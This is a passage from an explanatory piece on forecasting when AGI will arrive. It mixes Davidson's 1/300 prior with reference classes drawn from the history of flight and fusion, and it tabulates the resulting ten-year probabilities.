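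The same formulas can show how much the history of flight changes an AGI forecast. The Wrights flew 94 years after Cayley's 1809 forecast, which gives a first-year chance of 1/95. If serious work began only in 1885, flight took 18 years and the chance is 1/19. The table mixes each of these chances with Davidson's 1/300 and reduces the weight of whichever figure made 70 years without AGI less likely. It shows the resulting chance of AGI in the ten years from the end of 2026.

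| Initial weight on flight | If flight took 94 years | If flight took 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| 100% | 5.7% | 10.2% |

The starting date for aviation makes almost no difference unless flight gets most of the weight. A model that predicted AGI within about 18 years of 1956 fits the next 70 years so poorly that it has little effect on the result.

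Including fusion lowers the figures in the bottom row, because the 71 years of effort since Bhabha's forecast have not produced a power plant. Flight and fusion together then give one success in 165 years, or in 89 years if the count for aviation starts in 1885, and the chance of AGI within ten years falls to 4.1% or 5.9% respectively.

All these percentages look far too low in late 2026 because Davidson deliberately left out any evidence about how close AI is to AGI. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems of the time were far from AGI. The person who went into isolation in 1956 would not know that AI solves famous mathematical problems or writes software, but someone who does know should use that evidence.

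His method still helps show how little the history of flight changes the estimate, since giving it full weight instead of none raises the ten-year chance by at most eight percentage points. The choice of forecast matters more, because the expert panel's median date of 2050, combined with the past error ratios, implies about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, while the AI Futures Project's dates imply more than 80%, even after allowing a 10% chance of long delay.
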